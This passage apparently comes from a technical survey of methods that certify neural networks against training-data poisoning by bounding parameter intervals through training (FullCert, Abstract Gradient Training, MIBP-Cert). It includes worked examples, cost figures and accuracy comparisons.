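All the methods so far treat the weights at each step as known and bound the outputs over a range of inputs. Since 2024, researchers have also bounded the weights themselves, to cover changes to the training data.

The newer methods mainly address data poisoning, an attack that alters training examples so that a network trained on them misbehaves, which ordinary certificates don't cover. They compute an interval for each parameter that contains every value training could have given it if someone had altered the data within stated limits. If every network with parameters in these intervals classifies a test input correctly, no permitted alteration could have made the prediction wrong. The guarantee assumes that the initial weights, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate stay fixed.

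### One training step with intervals

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, carry intervals through the whole of each training step:

1. Replace each training input with a box of radius ε and bound the outputs of every layer.
2. Bound the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs.
3. Carry these gradient intervals back through the layers to get an interval for the gradient of each parameter.
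4. Subtract the learning rate times that interval from the parameter's current interval.

The layer rule has to change because the weights now vary too. If the weight matrix has centre W and radius R, and the inputs have centre μ and radius r, the outputs have

centre Wμ and radius |W|r + R(|μ| + r),

before adding the bias. With R = 0 this is the IBP rule. It takes three matrix products, and even a single product can be loose. If a weight and an input both lie in [0, 2], their product lies in [0, 4], but the rule gives [−2, 4].

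Bounding the parameters throughout a run of 100 steps on a three-layer network means passing intervals through about 300 layers forwards and 300 backwards. Looseness in the bounds carries over from one step to the next. Ordinary certified training avoids this because it starts each step with exact weights.

### Why the intervals widen even at an optimum

Take a model with one parameter θ, one training value x and the loss (θ − x)²/2. The gradient is θ − x, so a step with learning rate 0.1 changes θ to θ − 0.1(θ − x). If x = 0, the optimum is θ = 0 and each step multiplies θ by 0.9. Suppose earlier steps have left θ in [−0.1, 0.1]. The next step shrinks the true interval to [−0.09, 0.09].

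Interval arithmetic gives a gradient in [−0.1, 0.1], and subtracting a tenth of it from [−0.1, 0.1] gives [−0.11, 0.11]. The interval widens by 10%, even though the actual update moves every value in the original interval towards the optimum or leaves it there. This happens because, as in the two-neuron network, the calculation treats two copies of the same quantity as if they could vary independently.

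Subtracting intervals adds their radii, so at every step the parameter interval's new radius is its old radius plus the learning rate times the gradient's radius. In the next table, θ starts at exactly 0 and the training value x can lie anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1].

| Steps | True radius of θ | Radius from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.159 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 11.6 |
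| 100 | 0.100 | 1,378 |

Lorenz and colleagues trace the divergence to the point where the parameter interval includes the optimum. Gradient descent converges on simple problems because the gradient has the same sign as the parameter minus its optimal value, so their product is positive. In the example that product is θ², but interval arithmetic bounds it by [−0.01, 0.01], which includes negative values and so no longer rules out a step in the wrong direction.

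They conclude that training should use few steps and a small learning rate, but a smaller rate usually needs more steps. In the example, 200 steps at a rate of 0.05 give a radius of 1,729, worse than 100 steps at 0.1. In their own tests, the learning rate hardly affected certified accuracy, which stayed between 71% and 75% for rates from 0.01 to 10, while results at the same ε varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of 11 points.

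### What FullCert costs and certifies

Interval training has the same asymptotic complexity as ordinary training because each operation takes a constant factor more work, but the measured overhead was large. On Two-Moons, a synthetic set of points in the plane that form two interleaved half circles, 100 epochs took 7.6 seconds with bounds and 0.5 without, so the added time was about 14 times the ordinary training time. On MNIST 1/7, which keeps only the digits one and seven, an epoch took 2 seconds with bounds and 0.38 without, so the added time was about 4.3 times the ordinary training time.

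Lorenz and colleagues attribute the extra time to their software. PyTorch, the standard library they compare against, cannot automatically differentiate through intervals, so they wrote their own layers and gradients, which are less optimised. The overhead was smaller on the larger task, which supports this explanation, since fixed delays take up a smaller share of the time when each operation does more work.

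Loose bounds limited FullCert more than computing time did. Trained from scratch, its networks reached a certified accuracy of about 75% on Two-Moons at ε = 0.001 and 60% on MNIST 1/7 at ε = 0.0001, where guessing would get about 50%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level in an ordinary image file is 0.0039, which is 39 times the MNIST radius. These certificates are harder to obtain because they cover changes to the test input as well as to all the training inputs.

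In a separate test with two-layer networks on Two-Moons, average certified accuracy was 83.9% at ε = 0.0001, 71.5% at 0.01 and 36.7% at 0.1. Some runs at the largest radius failed to converge. Starting from a network already trained on 100 trusted examples helped, because it left fewer steps to run with intervals.

### Limiting how many examples change

FullCert covers an attacker who can alter every training example. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) also covers attackers who can change, remove or replace at most n examples. It bounds each example's gradient separately, then finds the worst-case average gradient for each parameter.

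For instance, suppose four examples have gradients 1, 2, 3 and 10 for some parameter, and an attacker may remove one. Removing the 1 gives the highest average, 5, and removing the 10 gives the lowest, 2. The update then uses the interval [2, 5]. If the attacker can replace examples instead, the method limits every gradient entry to [−κ, κ], since a new example could otherwise change the average by any amount. This limit changes the training itself, and the guarantee applies only to networks trained with the same limit.

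The averages loosen the bounds further because the worst example to remove may differ between parameters, while a real attacker has to pick the same examples for all of them. The calculation also allows n changes in every batch, so large batches give tighter bounds.

Each interval operation takes at most four times the ordinary computation, so the overhead could be up to three times the ordinary computation. Sosnin and colleagues say the runtime overhead is typically below "2x" in practice, but they don't list the timings. They also adapt CROWN to uncertain weights for the forward pass, which takes four times CROWN's usual computation. They keep plain intervals for the backward pass because linear bounds on the loss gradient tend to be looser.

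Their method handles far more data than FullCert's experiments used. The last column below gives an upper limit on the number of gradient steps, calculated from the dataset size, batch size and number of epochs.

| Task | Examples in dataset | What trains with bounds | Steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | Network with 50 hidden neurons | 205 |
| MNIST, altered labels | 60,000 | Linear model on 32 features | 3 |
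| Retinal scans | 97,477 | Last dense layer of a small convolutional network | 34 |
| Steering angles from road images | 31,573 | Dense layers of a convolutional network | 8 |
| Film reviews | 40,000 | Network with 100 hidden neurons, on features from the language model GPT-2 | 3 |

Most of these runs therefore take very few steps to keep looseness from accumulating, and the convolutional layers of the image networks stay fixed. On the electricity data, wider or deeper networks had weaker guarantees.

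Some of the certificates are still useful. The network for retinal scans learned a new class of abnormality from batches of 6,000 images, half of them from that class. If an attacker mislabels fewer than 600 images per batch, the network's certified accuracy stays above its accuracy before this extra training.

On MNIST, the method took a few seconds. An alternative that trains 3,000 models on different parts of the data took about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees in every case tested.

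### How much looseness comes from each step

Sosnin and colleagues also measured directly how loose the bounds are, using a problem small enough to solve exactly. They trained a model with ten parameters on 128 points for 14 steps and allowed an attacker to flip one label. In the exact method, the training steps are written as a mixed-integer program, and a solver finds the smallest and largest possible value of each parameter. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem that combines continuous variables with yes-or-no choices, such as whether to flip a given label.

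The program can cover the whole run or a few steps at a time, with plain intervals passed from one group of steps to the next. The width below is the sum of the ten interval widths at the end of training.

| Method | Steps solved together | Total width | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear relaxation | 14 | 207.7 | 157 |
| Exact program | 1 | 198.5 | 290 |
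| Exact program | 5 | 52.2 | 54,634 |
| Exact program | 14 | 15.3 | 3,240 |

Retraining with every possible label flip confirmed that the width of 15.3 is exact. The bounds from interval arithmetic are therefore 22 times too wide after only 14 steps. Solving each step exactly reduces this to 13 times. Most of the remaining excess comes from reducing the parameters to separate intervals after each step, which discards the relations between parameters.

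The five-step version took longer than solving the whole run at once, probably because its later problems start from wide intervals and can each run up to the one-hour limit. For a single label flip among 128 points, retraining 128 times gets the answer more easily, but this becomes impractical when an attacker can flip many labels and impossible when the changes are continuous.

### MIBP-Cert: exact steps with intervals between them

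*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) solves each training step exactly and keeps only intervals between steps. It minimises and maximises the updated value of every parameter, subject to constraints that describe the forward pass, the loss, the gradients and the update. This takes two optimisation problems per parameter, so a network with 102 parameters needs 204 per step.

This keeps the dependencies that interval arithmetic loses within a step. In the one-parameter example it gives the correct [−0.09, 0.09], so intervals can shrink. Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the forward pass with a small network that subtracts ReLU(x₁ + x₂) from ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With both inputs in [0, 2], FullCert's output interval is [−4, 2], while the exact interval is [−4, 0].

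They argue that exact steps keep training stable, and saw no divergence in their experiments. But the box kept after each step still contains combinations of parameters that no real run could reach, and the 14-step test above suggests these can account for much of the looseness.

The table compares certified accuracy after training on altered data.

| Data and radius | FullCert | Abstract Gradient Training | MIBP-Cert |
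|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons, 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| Two-Moons, 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Two-Moons, 0.01 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Iris flowers, two classes, 0.1 | 88% | – | 100% |
| Iris flowers, two classes, 0.3 | 20% | – | 40% |
| Breast cancer, 0.001 | 83% | – | 94% |
| Breast cancer, 0.01 | 38% | – | 51% |

Tighter bounds made no difference on Two-Moons at the two smaller radii, but they added about ten percentage points or more at a radius of 0.01. The comparison there is fairer with Abstract Gradient Training than with FullCert, because Lorenz and colleagues retrained Abstract Gradient Training in an equivalent setup but copied the FullCert figures from the earlier paper. The Iris test set has only 25 flowers, so each one counts for four percentage points.

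They also claim much more consistent results, with a standard deviation of 0.06 at the largest Two-Moons radius, compared with 11.2 for FullCert, but the two figures are probably in different units. With 200 test points, accuracy changes in steps of half a percentage point, so runs that average 81.4% must vary by more than 0.06 percentage points. If 0.06 is a fraction, it equals six percentage points, about half of FullCert's variation.

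On a training set of 100 points, an epoch at the smallest radius took 19 seconds with MIBP-Cert and 0.014 seconds with FullCert, a factor of almost 1,400. Larger radii took longer. MIBP-Cert's running time also increases quickly as the network grows. At a radius of 0.01, the first epoch took 0.75 seconds with 27 parameters, 4.79 with 102 and 27.7 with 152. Adding layers had a similar effect, and a six-layer network with 147 parameters took 22.1 seconds.

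A network with 5.6 times as many parameters took 37 times as long, although Lorenz and colleagues describe the time as roughly following the number of parameters. Increasing the perturbation radius can add even more work for the solver. With batches of 100, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the number of cases the solver explored in the first two steps from 116 to 174,552.

The programs can represent changes to the data that a box cannot. In a health survey of 714 older adults, Lorenz and colleagues allowed each missing answer about mental health to take any valid value, and 98.6% of the test predictions provably stayed the same. When they instead allowed for people rating their mental health one level too high, the share was 91.5%. The test set had about 71 people, so one prediction lacked a guarantee in the first analysis and six did in the second.

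### Using parameter bounds to predict performance on new data

Parameter bounds can also help bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new data and on its training data. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses Abstract Gradient Training to bound how much the loss could change if one training example were different. If the loss could change only slightly, the expected gap is also small.

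The result has to hold for other datasets from the same source, so the method also bounds the effect of replacing many training examples at once, giving less weight to bounds for larger numbers of replacements. It then multiplies the largest weighted bound by a safety factor, which is about 3.9 at 95% confidence for one simple choice of weights. With that choice and 10,000 training examples, the bounds that matter most are those for about 100 replacements, so the parameter intervals have to stay narrow when far more than one example changes.

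Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker claim that their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound methods and take a constant number of training runs to compute. They prove that the bound can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, but this result does not include any looseness from the interval calculation.
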